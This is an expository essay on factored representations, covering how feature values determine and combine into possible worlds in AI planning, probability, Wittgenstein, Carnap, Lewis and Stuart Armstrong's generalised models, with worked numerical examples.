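# Factored representations of the world: how feature values determine possible worlds

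## Worlds, features and the maps between them

A factored representation describes each way the world could be by a list of feature values, much as a form describes a person by the entries in its boxes. Artificial intelligence researchers have long used such lists to keep planning problems manageable, and statisticians use them to express which quantities depend on which others. More recently, a few researchers who study the theory of agents have tried to define time, causation and choice in terms of them. In all these uses the lists have to match up with worlds, and the match fails if a complete list fits several worlds or none.

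### Worlds, features and partitions

A *world* is one complete way things could be, at whatever level of detail the modeller has chosen. *Possible Worlds, Variables, and Constraints*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a crossword, where each way of filling in the grid is a world. Two bits give four worlds: 00, 01, 10 and 11.

A *feature*, or variable, is a question with exactly one answer in each world. "What is the first bit?", "What is the second bit?" and "Are the bits equal?" are all features of the two-bit worlds. "Harry's height" does not have exactly one answer until someone specifies which Harry, at what moment and in which units. The textbook's test for this is the clarity principle, under which an omniscient agent who knew what all the symbols meant should be able to work out the value.

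| World | First bit | Second bit | Bits equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |

A column of this table can be represented mathematically as a function or as a *partition*. The function takes a world and returns the feature's value, which is also how the same textbook's *Probability* defines a random variable. The partition leaves out the values and records only which worlds share one. It divides the worlds into groups, called parts, that do not overlap and together cover every world. The first bit gives the parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}, the second bit gives {00, 10} and {01, 11}, and equality gives {00, 11} and {01, 10}. "Are the bits equal?" and "Are the bits different?" are different functions but give the same partition, because swapping yes and no leaves every world in the same group.

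In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works with partitions throughout. He calls one partition *finer* than another if any two worlds that share a part in the first also share a part in the second. A finer partition distinguishes more, so anyone who knows which part of it a world is in can work out the world's part in the coarser one. The finest partition, given by the question "Which string is it?", puts each world in its own part. The coarsest is given by a constant feature, such as "How many bits are there?", and puts all worlds in one part.

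### From worlds to lists, and from lists to worlds

A *feature vector* gives one value for each of several features. The set of all feature vectors is the *Cartesian product* of the features' value sets, so it contains every way of picking one value from each set, and its size is the product of their sizes. The first and second bits give 2 × 2 = 4 vectors. Adding the equality feature gives 8, although there are still only four worlds.

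A formalism can take worlds as primitive and define features as functions on them, or take features as primitive and define a world as an assignment of a value to every feature. The textbook presents these as alternatives, and Garrabrant describes the same choice for his own formalism in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, where one can introduce a set and break it into factors, or introduce the factors and take their product.

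Suppose the worlds come first, and call the features *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ. There is then a *reading map*, which sends each world to its list of answers:

*r*(*w*) = (*f*₁(*w*), …, *f*ₙ(*w*)).

The two ways for the match to fail are the two ways for this map to fall short of a one-to-one correspondence.

*Determination* requires that a full feature vector be true of at most one world, which means that the map *r* is injective. *Free combination* requires that every feature vector be true of at least one world, which means that *r* is surjective onto the product. A *factorisation* is a set of non-constant features that meets both requirements.

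| Features | Vectors | Determination | Free combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 2 | fails: (0) fits 00 and 01 | holds |
| First bit, second bit, equality | 8 | holds | fails: (0, 0, no) fits nothing |
| First bit, "Are both bits 1?" | 4 | fails: (0, no) fits 00 and 01 | fails: (0, yes) fits nothing |
| First bit, second bit | 4 | holds | holds |
| First bit, equality | 4 | holds | holds |

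The third row shows that having as many vectors as worlds is not enough, because one vector covers two worlds and another covers none. In the last row, each vector picks out exactly one world. For example, if the first bit is 0 and the bits are equal, the world is 00. This choice of features may look odd, because people do not usually treat equality as a basic property of a string and derive the second bit from it. The second bit and equality also make a factorisation. Garrabrant lists all three pairs, in a different notation, among the factorisations of a four-element set, and nothing in the set of worlds itself favours the familiar pair, the two bits.

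Ordinary models often break one condition or the other. The *Probability* chapter pictures ten worlds, each a shape at some position, and uses two features, whether the shape is filled and whether it is a circle, a triangle or a star. Four of the worlds are filled circles that differ only in position, so they have the same feature vector. Some overlap was unavoidable, because two features with two and three values give only six vectors for ten worlds. Free combination fails wherever there are constraints. In the textbook's *Variables and Constraints*, three activities each take place on one of four dates, which gives 64 combinations, but the rules about their order allow only four.

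A map can also go from vectors to worlds, and it can be many-to-one. For example, suppose a vector consists of three bits (*a*, *b*, *c*), and its world is the string *ab* if *c* is 0, or *ab* with both bits flipped if *c* is 1. Eight vectors then map to four worlds, two to each; (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give 00. A vector therefore holds more detail than its world. Every full vector still fixes one world, but in the world 00 *a* can be either 0 or 1, so *a* is a feature of the underlying vector rather than of the world. It is useful to call a point of the product a *state* when it plays this role, and to keep "world" for what the map sends it to.

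*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement. It starts with a product of finite sets and adds a function from that product to a set of possible observations. The function need not be one-to-one, and a variable counts as unobserved if the observation does not determine its value.

### Why planners use factored states

A few features can describe many states, since *n* yes/no features describe up to 2ⁿ. Thirty of them are enough for 1,073,741,824 states, and the textbook's *Agent Design Space* notes that thirty propositions may be easier to specify and reason with than a billion states. Features help little with a thermostat that is either off or heating in a room that is cold, comfortable or hot, because there are only six states. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of a robot that fetches mail and coffee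 in an office. Six features describe its situation: its location (five values), the lab's tidiness (five values), and four yes/no features, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. Together they give 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, and every further yes/no feature doubles the number.

Boutilier and colleagues stress that feature-based descriptions often reveal structure in a problem that an algorithm can exploit. For example, tidying the lab changes how tidy it is but doesn't move the mail. Short descriptions alone would not make planning easier if every feature depended on all the others.

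The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a table of probabilities for the next state, given the present state and the action. In a *factored* Markov decision process a state is a feature vector, and each feature's next value depends on only a few features of the present state. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, give a small one. An administrator looks after four computers in a ring, each either working or failed, and at every step may reboot one of them or do nothing. She earns money for each working machine. A rebooted machine is certain to work at the next step. For any other machine, the chance depends on its own condition and that of the one neighbour before it in the ring:

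| Neighbour now | Machine now | Chance that the machine works next |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 |
| failed | working | 0.475 |
| working | failed | 0.0475 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 |

To get the probability of a whole next state, multiply the four machines' probabilities:

*P*(*x*′ | *x*, *action*) = ∏ᵢ *P*(*x*′ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ₋₁, *action*).

Suppose machine 1 has failed and the others are working. If the administrator does nothing, machine 1 must recover by itself, machine 2 must keep working despite its failed neighbour, and the other two must avoid the ordinary risk of failure for all four to work at the next step. The chance of this is 0.0475 × 0.475 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 2%. If she reboots machine 1, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to about 43%.

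The factored model needs only four numbers and the rule about rebooting. An unfactored model would need a table of 1,280 entries, one for each combination of 16 present states, 16 next states and 5 actions. A ring of forty such machines would have more than a trillion states, but its factored model would need only the same four numbers and rule.

Even when the problem is written down compactly, exact methods compute a value for each state, the total reward to expect from there on, so the list of values is as long as the list of states. The dependencies are local at each step, but over many steps a failure in one machine can spread around the ring. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the values with a sum of functions, each depending on a few features, and report experiments on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2008), a paper on learning such models,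 aims more generally for algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of features, where the standard ones are exponential.

Planning research uses both directions as well. In *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, a map applied to the agent's history produces the feature vector, so the features describe something that exists before them. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) assumes that the state space is a product of smaller ones. Determination and free combination then hold automatically, because a state is just its feature vector.

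### Probability, independence and causal graphs

A *probability distribution* on a finite set of worlds gives each world a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability that a feature has a certain value is the total for the worlds in that part of its partition. Two features *X* and *Y* are *independent* if, for all values *x* and *y*,

*P*(*X* = *x* and *Y* = *y*) = *P*(*X* = *x*) × *P*(*Y* = *y*),

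which amounts to this: learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other.

If two fair coins choose the bits, each of the four worlds has probability 1/4 and the two bits are independent. The first bit is also independent of whether the bits are equal, since they are equal half the time whatever the first bit is. If each coin instead gives a 1 with probability 0.9, the two bits remain independent, but they are equal with probability 0.9 when the first bit is 1 and with probability 0.1 when it is 0. The two bits are independent in both cases because separate coins produce them, but the independence of the first bit and equality depended on the particular probabilities.

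*X* is *conditionally independent* of *Y* given *Z* if, once *Z* is known, learning *Y* does not change the probabilities for *X*. The textbook's *Reasoning with Uncertainty* writes this as *P*(*X* | *Y*, *Z*) = *P*(*X* | *Z*), wherever these probabilities exist. Independent variables may not be conditionally independent, because conditioning on an event can make them dependent. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the two coins. Given that the coins agree, only the worlds 00 and 11 remain, so either bit reveals the other.

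Conversely, a many-to-one map can produce a world with dependent features from independent ones, as the three-bit states show. Let *a* and *b* each be 1 with probability 0.1, let *c* be a fair coin, and let all three be independent. The worlds 00 and 11 then have probability 0.41 each, and 01 and 10 have 0.09 each. If we observe only the worlds, their two bits are strongly correlated. Each is 1 half of the time, but when the first is 1, the second is also 1 with probability 0.82. Given *c*, the correlation disappears.

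A *causal graph* is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables and whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. In the fire-alarm example from the textbook's *Belief Networks*, arrows run from fire and from tampering to the alarm, and from the alarm to people leaving the building. Leaving is therefore conditionally independent of fire given the alarm.

### Where the features come from

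Somebody chose the features in each of these examples. For a planner, choosing features is ordinary design work, and there is usually more than one sensible choice. A crossword can have a feature for each numbered entry, with words as the values, or a feature for each square, with letters as the values. Both versions allow the same solved grids but use different constraints. In the first, crossing words must have the same letter where they meet, and in the second, each run of letters must spell a word.

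Agent foundations is a field closely tied to AI safety that seeks mathematical accounts of what an agent is and how it can reason about a world that contains it. Researchers in this field cannot leave the features to a designer so easily. An agent inside the world needs a model of its surroundings to predict what its actions would do, and *World model*, a short introduction to the subject, describes identifying which abstractions an AI system uses in its model as a core problem. Dependencies can also form loops. A chess player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, which depends on the move. The AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) presents Garrabrant's work as a way to model such dependencies without assuming belief or agency at the start.

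The same worry applies to causal inference. Judea Pearl's methods can often recover which variables come before which from statistical data, but Garrabrant objects that they assume the reasoner is "handed" a collection of variables, which already solves much of the problem. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, may reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that with images, the data consist of pixels, while the causes are things like the positions of objects. These positions are functions of the pixels, but nobody has supplied the functions.

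One remedy would be to start from the set of worlds alone and count every partition of it as a variable. For the two-bit worlds, this would treat the first bit, the second bit and whether the bits are equal as equally basic variables, although any two of them determine the third. Garrabrant found that Pearl's standard methods cannot infer temporal order among variables that determine one another in this way, and he built his own formalism on products of sets instead of graphs.

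## Whether features should fix the world and combine freely

A product of sets has both determination and free combination built in, but someone can accept one condition without the other. The arguments for them are quite different, and determination is much easier to defend.

### What goes wrong when worlds share a vector

Suppose the worlds are two-bit strings, an agent's only feature is the first bit, and the agent wants the two bits to be equal. The worlds 00 and 01 both have the vector (0), but the agent wants only 00. A belief, preference or prediction in terms of features is a rule *g* that takes a vector and returns an answer. If two worlds have the same vector, *r*(*w*) = *r*(*w*′), then *g*(*r*(*w*)) = *g*(*r*(*w*′)), so no rule can favour 00 over 01.

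Averaging over the worlds that share a feature vector can hide the effect of an action. If the agent wants the two bits to be equal, and 00 and 01 are equally likely, it could give the vector (0) a score of 1/2. Suppose the agent can also copy the first bit into the second. This raises the chance of equal bits from 1/2 to 1, but the vector is still (0) and its score is still 1/2, so the agent's scoring gives it no reason to take the action.

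If no two worlds share a vector, this problem cannot arise, whatever the agent cares about. Let *h* be any function on worlds, such as a variable or a utility function. Define *g*(*v*) as the value of *h* at the one world with vector *v*, and give *g* any value on vectors that fit no world. Then *h*(*w*) = *g*(*r*(*w*)) for every world *w*. Conversely, suppose every function on worlds is a function of the features. Then for any world *w*, the function that is 1 at *w* and 0 everywhere else is also a function of the features, so no other world can have *w*'s vector. The features can therefore express every difference between worlds exactly when they determine the world.

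This only guarantees that *g* exists. An arbitrary utility function may still need a table with an entry for every world.

### Merged worlds and missing features

One objection is that determination is too easy to achieve, because we can make any features determine the world without learning anything. We can merge the worlds that share a feature vector, so that four filled circles in different positions become a single world, "filled circle". Or we can keep the worlds as they are and add the feature "Which world is this?"

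The objection holds if we may adjust the worlds to suit the features. But merging worlds is harmless only when everything the model has to express is the same across them. For example, a model of an agent that wants two bits to be equal cannot merge 00 with 01, because the agent's utility is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. So we should choose the set of worlds to fit the model's purpose before looking at the features, and the features may then fail to determine the world.

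Merging worlds can also prevent features from combining freely. If two coins are indistinguishable, we can merge "first heads, second tails" with "first tails, second heads". This reduces the four worlds to three, with two heads, one head or no heads. The number of worlds in a factorisation is the product of the numbers of values its features can take. Since three is prime, the only factorisation left has one feature with three values.

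Whether such worlds are the same is an old question in metaphysics. David Lewis's *Critical Notice* (1992) reviews D. M. Armstrong's theory that the pattern of properties alone identifies a possibility, so worlds that differ only in which individuals have those properties must be merged.

If features must combine freely, a feature that names the world can't be added to others that distinguish between worlds. For two-bit strings, "Which string is it?" and "What is the first bit?" together give 4 × 2 = 8 vectors for four worlds, and "the string is 01 and its first bit is 1" fits none of them. The naming feature can belong to a factorisation only by itself, and then it doesn't describe how the world is put together.

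A different worry is that no real agent has features that fix everything. Wittgenstein (1922), writing about Newtonian mechanics in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, gives an example that illustrates this. A square mesh covers a white surface with irregular black spots, and each square is described as black or white. A finer mesh brings the description as close to the surface as you like, and a coarse mesh of triangles may sometimes do better than a finer one of squares. But at any given fineness, two surfaces that differ only in small details within the squares can have the same description.

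If worlds are as detailed as the universe, determination is false of practically every agent. It still helps to distinguish harmful omissions from harmless ones. Suppose a model of the ring of computers tracks machine 2 but not machine 1. Machine 2's chance of failing depends on whether machine 1 is working, so the model has to average over the two cases. The right average depends on how often machine 1 fails, so it changes when the administrator starts rebooting machine 1. Leaving out the machines' colour would be harmless, because colour doesn't affect whether they fail.

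A conditional requirement survives both objections. The features should separate any two worlds that differ in a way that matters for the model's purpose. An agent can be wrong about which differences matter, and the fact that its feature values determine a world does not reveal the mistake.

### Wittgenstein's independent propositions

Free combination is a more demanding condition, since the features cannot constrain one another at all. The *Tractatus* is its classic statement and a central text of logical atomism, the view that all truths rest on simple facts that do not depend on each other.

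The simplest propositions, which Wittgenstein calls elementary, each assert that one atomic fact exists. A list of them all, with each marked true or false, describes the world completely, so they satisfy determination. They also satisfy free combination, because no elementary proposition can contradict another or follow from it, and any fact can be the case or not while everything else stays the same. Elementary propositions are therefore yes/no features that together make a factorisation.

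Wittgenstein also counts the possibilities. Out of *n* atomic facts, the number of ways for exactly *k* to exist is the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*), so the total is

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*) = 2ⁿ.

For three facts this is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8. Every other proposition is a truth-function of the elementary ones, meaning that their truth values determine whether it is true or false. Two elementary propositions give a truth table with four rows, and since a proposition can be true or false in each row, there are 2⁴ = 16 truth-functions. Wittgenstein lists all sixteen, from the tautology, which is true in every row, to the contradiction, which is true in none.

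He needed elementary propositions to be independent because he held that all necessity is logical and that logical truths are tautologies. If two elementary propositions could exclude each other, a row of the truth table would be impossible for a reason the table did not show.

Colour is the obvious problem for free combination. A speck in the visual field must have some colour, and it cannot have two. The *Tractatus* accepts that "this point is red" and "this point is green" contradict each other and concludes that they cannot both be elementary propositions. A deeper analysis would have to show that their conflict is an ordinary contradiction. The book offers only a comparison with physics, where a particle cannot have two velocities, or be in two places, at the same time. It is hard to see how this helps, because two positions exclude each other in the same way that two colours do.

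Wittgenstein once thought that a statement of degree consists of smaller statements joined by "and", plus a closing clause, like a list of what is in your pocket that ends "and nothing else". In *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), he tried to carry out this analysis and found that it failed. Let *E*(*b*) mean that a thing has one unit of brightness. Two units would then be "*E*(*b*) and *E*(*b*)", but repeating a statement adds nothing, so this attributes only one unit. If the units are instead distinct, *b*′ and *b*″, we could ask which of them a thing with just one unit has, and he thought this question absurd.

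He concluded that statements of degree cannot be analyzed further, that numbers must appear in atomic propositions themselves, and that atomic propositions can exclude one another after all. According to the preface to a Ukrainian translation of the paper, this was his last attempt at the problem, and he gave up the theory of elementary propositions the next year.

### Red and green at one point

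Take a single point and two yes/no features, "Is it red?" and "Is it green?" There are four vectors and three worlds:

| Red? | Green? | World |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | none |
| yes | no | red |
| no | yes | green |
| no | no | some other colour |

The feature values determine the world, but not every combination of them is possible. Wittgenstein omits the top row from the same truth table and blames ordinary notation for letting us write that row.

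One repair is to forbid the combination, so that a world is one of the three permitted vectors. Stuart Armstrong does this in his generalised models, where the set of worlds can be any subset of the vectors. This keeps the original features, but the modeller has to supply the rules, possibly many of them. Ten colours with a yes/no feature each give 1,024 vectors but only 11 worlds, counting "none of these". Removing the other vectors takes 45 rules, one for each pair of colours.

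The features "red" and "green" also cannot be independent under any probability distribution that gives both a nonzero probability. Independence would require *P*(red) × *P*(green) to equal *P*(red and green), which is zero because the point cannot be both colors. Nor can we always change one feature while holding the other fixed. If we start from the world where the point is red and change the answer to "Is it green?" to yes while keeping the point red, the result is not a possible world.

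The other repair is to replace both features with one, "What colour is it?", whose values are red, green and other. Each of the three vectors then matches one of the three worlds. This is close to what Wittgenstein had in mind when he compared a place in the visual field to a chair with room for only one person. Since three is prime, using a single feature is also the only way to get a factorisation without changing the worlds.

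With a single colour feature, the modeller has to list all the alternatives in advance. To distinguish blue from the remaining colours, she must split the value "other", whereas before she could have just added a question. "Is it red?" is no longer a feature, and its answer is worked out from the colour. The repair also doesn't explain why a point cannot have two colours, because a feature has one value in each world by definition. This hardly matters for planning, but the *Tractatus* was supposed to explain this kind of impossibility.

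In the textbook's scheduling problem, the same repair would go too far and bring back the single feature "Which world is this?", with the four permitted schedules as its values. Garrabrant still requires features to combine freely, because this lets him prove results about time and independence that restricted sets of vectors do not support.

Young, a philosopher at the University of Dundee, argues that the colour problem, which some think defeated the original project, can be solved. His solution treats each atomic fact as a bit in a logical space and elementary propositions as coordinates that locate the bits. A simple code, not necessarily his, shows why bits might help. Two bits can encode four colours, one for each combination. With only three colours, either one combination is unused or two combinations encode the same colour.

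### Carnap's bachelors

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of logic and science who counted Wittgenstein among his main influences, built the same idea into formal languages. His *state-description* contains either each atomic sentence of a language or its negation, which makes it a feature vector with yes/no values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that Carnap used the set of all state-descriptions as his set of logically possible worlds, and that a sentence is logically necessary if it is true in all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* suggests that Wittgenstein's perfect language reflects the structure of the world, whereas Carnap would ask whether a language is useful for describing it.

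A useful factored representation can still allow impossible combinations of feature values. Suppose two atomic sentences are "John is a bachelor" and "John is married". One of the four state-descriptions makes both true. Quine (1951) pointed out in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that truth in every state-description therefore captures truth by meaning only if the atomic sentences are independent. Otherwise, "No bachelor is married" counts as a factual claim that happens to be true. Quine added that Carnap recognized this limit and had designed his simplified language mainly to study probability and induction.

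Carnap (1952), in *Meaning Postulates*, ruled out some combinations by adding rules to the language, such as "for every *x*, if *x* is a bachelor then *x* is not married". The language keeps only the state-descriptions in which these meaning postulates hold. Carnap insisted that adding a postulate is a decision about how to use a word and does not depend on knowledge of the facts. Someone who would be astonished to see a raven that was not black can still use "raven" in a sense that allows for one. A modeller can likewise distinguish feature vectors that describe a possible world but never occur from those that describe no possible world.

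Carnap also worked out how the postulates change probabilities. If *m*(*k*) is the original weight of a state-description *k*, and *m*(*P*) is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which the postulates hold, each of those gets the new weight *m*(*k*)/*m*(*P*), which is the same as conditioning on the postulates. Suppose John's four state-descriptions start at 1/4 each. Then "bachelor" and "married" are independent, each with probability 1/2. Removing the impossible state-description leaves three with weight 1/3 each, so the probability that John is a bachelor is 1/3, and it falls to 0 if he is married.

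Better features can avoid the postulate. If the features are "Is John a man?" and "Is John married?", a bachelor can be defined as an unmarried man. All four combinations of answers now make sense, although the new features also distinguish married men from married women, which the old pair did not.

The logicians John Kemeny and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel independently noticed that a relation such as "warmer than" imposes restrictions. If *a* is warmer than *b* and *b* is warmer than *c*, then *a* must be warmer than *c*. Carnap considered this more serious than the problem with bachelors, because nobody can avoid it by replacing dependent predicates with independent ones that express the same things.

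Counting cases for three bodies supports him. There are nine atomic sentences, including "*a* is warmer than *a*", so there are 2⁹ = 512 state-descriptions. Carnap's two postulates are that the relation is transitive, as in the example, and that nothing is warmer than itself. They leave 19. Six of these are still wrong for temperatures, because they make one body warmer than another while the third is neither warmer nor cooler than either of them. If temperatures are numbers, the third body would have to share the temperature of both. A further postulate would remove these six and leave 13 possible orderings. Since 13 is prime, the orderings have no factorisation into two or more features. (Neither do the 19.)

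If each of the three bodies has its own temperature, the features combine freely again, and we can calculate which bodies are warmer than others. Three temperature levels are enough to produce all 13 orderings, but they give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 vectors, so some orderings correspond to more than one vector. The vectors therefore describe states that are more detailed than the worlds we began with.

According to Carnap, one can either keep the atomic sentences independent and give up primitive relations, at least of the customary kinds, or allow dependent primitives and add postulates. He granted that postulates complicate the theorems and calculations of inductive logic, but they give more freedom in choosing the primitives.

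### Recombination and supervenience

David Lewis, an American metaphysician, turned both conditions into claims about reality itself. His version of determination is *Humean supervenience*, after David Hume. He described the world as nothing more than "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact" (quoted in Ismael, *How to Be Humean*). Roughly, if you fix which fundamental qualities occur at which points of space and time, you fix everything else, including the laws of nature and what causes what. Each point has one feature, whose value is the set of fundamental qualities found there.

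*Humean Supervenience* (2015), a chapter in a companion to Lewis's work, divides the doctrine into three theses. The first is that truth depends on what there is. The second is anti-haecceitism, which denies that worlds can differ only in which individual plays which part, and so requires merging the two coin worlds. The third is that the only fundamental relations are spatiotemporal and that extended objects have no fundamental properties.

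The claim cannot cover every possible world. If there could be fundamental relations that have nothing to do with space and time, two worlds might match point for point and still differ in those relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contingency of Humean Supervenience* therefore suggests a weaker version, limited to worlds with no fundamental relations alien to ours. This is the missing-feature objection again, and it gets a similar answer, that the list of features is complete for a certain range of worlds.

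Lewis's counterpart to free combination is the principle of recombination in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. Under this principle, there are no necessary connections between wholly distinct things, so anything can occur with or without anything else. *Humean Supervenience?* describes the mosaic as an "irredundant" basis for everything else. If that only means that no part of the mosaic is dispensable, irredundancy is weaker than free combination. "Red?" and "Green?" are irredundant in that sense, because dropping either question leaves two of the three worlds with the same vector, but they do not combine freely.

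Properties such as mass and charge raise a version of the colour problem for recombination, because having one value seems to rule out the others. Lewis finds three ways D. M. Armstrong's theory, which recombines properties, could handle them. The exclusive properties may not be genuine, as with *F* and "not *F*", which are two answers to one yes/no question. They may share parts, as shapes do. Or the exclusion may hold only by a law of nature, in which case a particle with both unit positive and unit negative charge is possible, though our laws forbid it. Treating the table of colours in this last way would add a fourth world to match the fourth vector.

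Lewis thinks philosophers must be able to appeal to laws, because otherwise they would have to posit a hidden structure in electric charge that physicists have not found. But he sees a difficulty for Armstrong, who derives laws of exclusion from positive laws. A law that no *F* is *G* would follow from a law that every *F* is *H*, where *H* excludes *G*. Treating *H*'s exclusion of *G* as another law would start a regress, so it has to be necessary, and the theory was meant to avoid necessary exclusions.

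The possibilities also depend on which elements we recombine. Lewis notes that if the elements are whole particles, we can rearrange them but never get a new kind of particle. If the elements are properties, we can combine the mass of an electron with the charge of a quark. Even then, recombination adds no new elements. *Postscript to Principles* (2016) argues that no principle of recombination implies that anything can fail to exist, and that this conclusion needs a further assumption about which individuals are possible. A similar limit applies when modellers list the values a feature can take. If "absent" is not among the values for a machine's condition, no combination of values describes a ring with that machine missing.

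## Armstrong's generalised models

In Stuart Armstrong's generalised models, a feature may take no value at all, so they can describe a ring of computers with one machine missing without a special value for "absent". Armstrong (not the metaphysician whose theory Lewis reviewed) developed the formalism in 2020 and 2021 while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted a single format for very different models, from Newtonian mechanics to a person's moral outlook, to study what happens when someone replaces one with another. He was mainly concerned with goals, because people and AI systems have goals that depend on the features of some model, and a better model may have different features.

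### Worlds as sets of values

Armstrong's *Generalised models as a category* (2021) defines a model as a triple, *M* = (*F*, *E*, *Q*). *F* is a set of features, each with a label and a set of possible values. A possible world is any subset of the combined values of all the features. A value shared by several features counts once for each, so *n* values in total give 2ⁿ worlds. *E* is the set of worlds the model allows, each of which Armstrong calls an environment, and *Q* is a probability distribution on *E*.

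Suppose we draw one object from a bin, and our features are its colour (red or blue) and its texture (smooth or furred). The pool has four values, so there are 16 worlds. In four of them, such as {red, smooth}, each feature has exactly one value. In the other twelve, at least one feature has no value or more than one. For example, {red, blue, smooth} describes a smooth object in two colours. {red} could describe a spot of light, which has a colour but no texture, and the empty set describes an empty bin.

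Up to now, features have been questions with exactly one answer in each world. Armstrong also allows features with no answer, such as the temperature of a room that doesn't exist, and features with many, such as a person's potential running speed, which includes every speed up to the maximum. This is why he uses the power set, the set of all subsets, where an ordinary product would give only the four single-valued worlds.

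We can recover features in the stricter sense by asking whether the world contains each pooled value. For the bin, this gives four yes/no questions, whose 16 combinations of answers correspond one-to-one with the 16 worlds. These questions form a factorisation over all possible worlds, much like Wittgenstein's elementary propositions. *E* then removes some combinations, such as those containing two colours that exclude each other.

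For the bin, let *E* contain three worlds:

| Allowed world | Meaning | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| { } | empty bin | 0.1 |
| {red, smooth} | red, smooth object | 0.4 |
| {blue, furred} | blue, furred object | 0.5 |

Determination holds by construction. A world is a set of feature values, so two different worlds can't have the same values. Free combination is not required, and it fails here because *E* does not contain {red, furred}.

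If someone starts with a separate set of worlds, Armstrong advises adding features until they distinguish all of them. If no possible feature could distinguish some of the worlds, no observation could either, so the ratio of their probabilities would never change, and we could merge them and add their probabilities. This applies only to worlds that no feature could distinguish, so it doesn't justify leaving machine 1 out of a model of the computers.

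Armstrong also gives a small gas model, in which pressure and volume are whole numbers from 1 to 4, temperature is a whole number from 1 to 16, and temperature equals pressure times volume. The 24 pooled values give 16,777,216 worlds. Of these, 256 give each feature one value, and only 16 of those obey the law. *Q* gives each of the 16 a probability of 1/16. The model includes only the probabilities, not the equation, so a different equation with the same predictions would produce the same model.

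*Q* can also be partial, leaving the probability of some sets of worlds undefined, and its total need not be 1. We can use the gas law to calculate temperature from pressure and volume, but not to find how common each pressure is, and Armstrong did not want to require such information in every model.

In later posts, Armstrong dropped *E* and gave every world outside it probability 0. This is simpler, but it removes the distinction Carnap's raven illustrated between worlds that the model rules out and worlds that are possible but never occur.

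### Changing the features

Suppose we learn to cut the objects open and find that each contains either palladium or vanadium. The new model has three features, and its worlds are more detailed. To connect the two models, Armstrong uses a *relation* *r*, which is a set of pairs, each made of an old world and a new one. Here we pair two worlds when they agree on colour and texture:

| Old world | *Q*₀ | New worlds paired with it | *Q*₁ |
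|---|---|---|---|
| empty bin | 0.1 | empty bin | 0.1 |
| red, smooth | 0.4 | red, smooth, palladium | 0.38 |
| | | red, smooth, vanadium | 0.02 |
| blue, furred | 0.5 | blue, furred, vanadium | 0.49 |
| | | blue, furred, palladium | 0.01 |

For a set *A* of old worlds, let *r*(*A*) be the set of all new worlds paired with at least one member of *A*. For a set *B* of new worlds, let *r*⁻¹(*B*) be the set of all old worlds paired with at least one member of *B*. The relation is a *morphism* if, for every *A* and every *B*,

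*Q*₀(*A*) ≤ *Q*₁(*r*(*A*)) and *Q*₁(*B*) ≤ *Q*₀(*r*⁻¹(*B*)).

With partial distributions, the two sides of an inequality may instead both be undefined. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the pairs. Any probability that flows out of *A* must arrive in *r*(*A*), which may also receive probability from elsewhere.

We can check this for the red, smooth objects. In the forward direction, the old world satisfies 0.4 ≤ 0.38 + 0.02. In the backward direction, the new world with palladium satisfies 0.38 ≤ 0.4, and the two new worlds together satisfy 0.40 ≤ 0.4. The old world must have the same probability as the two new ones together, because going from it to them and back leads only to the old world. Armstrong calls a set that leads back only to itself *stable* and shows that a morphism preserves its probability. If the new model had given the two red, smooth worlds a total probability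 of 0.45, the backward inequality would fail and *r* would not be a morphism.

The inequalities must hold for sets of worlds as well as for single worlds. Suppose one model has red, orange and blue objects with probability 1/3 each, and another has objects containing palladium, vanadium and iron with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Red and orange objects can contain only palladium, while blue ones can contain any of the three metals. Each colour and each metal satisfies the inequalities individually. But red and orange together have probability 2/3, while palladium, the only metal they can contain, has probability 1/2. Armstrong's later post on imperfect morphisms, *Generalised models* (2021), restates the condition for single worlds only, so this example would satisfy it.

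Morphisms can be chained. If *r* connects a first model to a second and *p* connects the second to a third, then

*Q*₀(*A*) ≤ *Q*₁(*r*(*A*)) ≤ *Q*₂(*p*(*r*(*A*))),

and the same works backwards. Pairing each world with itself is also a morphism from a model to itself. These are the main requirements for what mathematicians call a *category*, a collection of objects with arrows between them that can be combined end to end.

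### The underlying model

In June 2021 Armstrong proved that every morphism comes with an *underlying model*, at least when there are finitely many worlds and both distributions are complete. It has the features of both models, and each of its worlds consists of a world from one model and a world from the other. Its distribution *Q*ᵣ gives positive probability only to pairs in the relation, and its totals reproduce the original distributions:

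∑ *Q*ᵣ(*w*₀, *w*₁) over all *w*₁ = *Q*₀(*w*₀), and ∑ *Q*ᵣ(*w*₀, *w*₁) over all *w*₀ = *Q*₁(*w*₁).

These totals are the *marginals* of *Q*ᵣ. In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) interprets the result to mean that the two models are consistent facets of one underlying reality.

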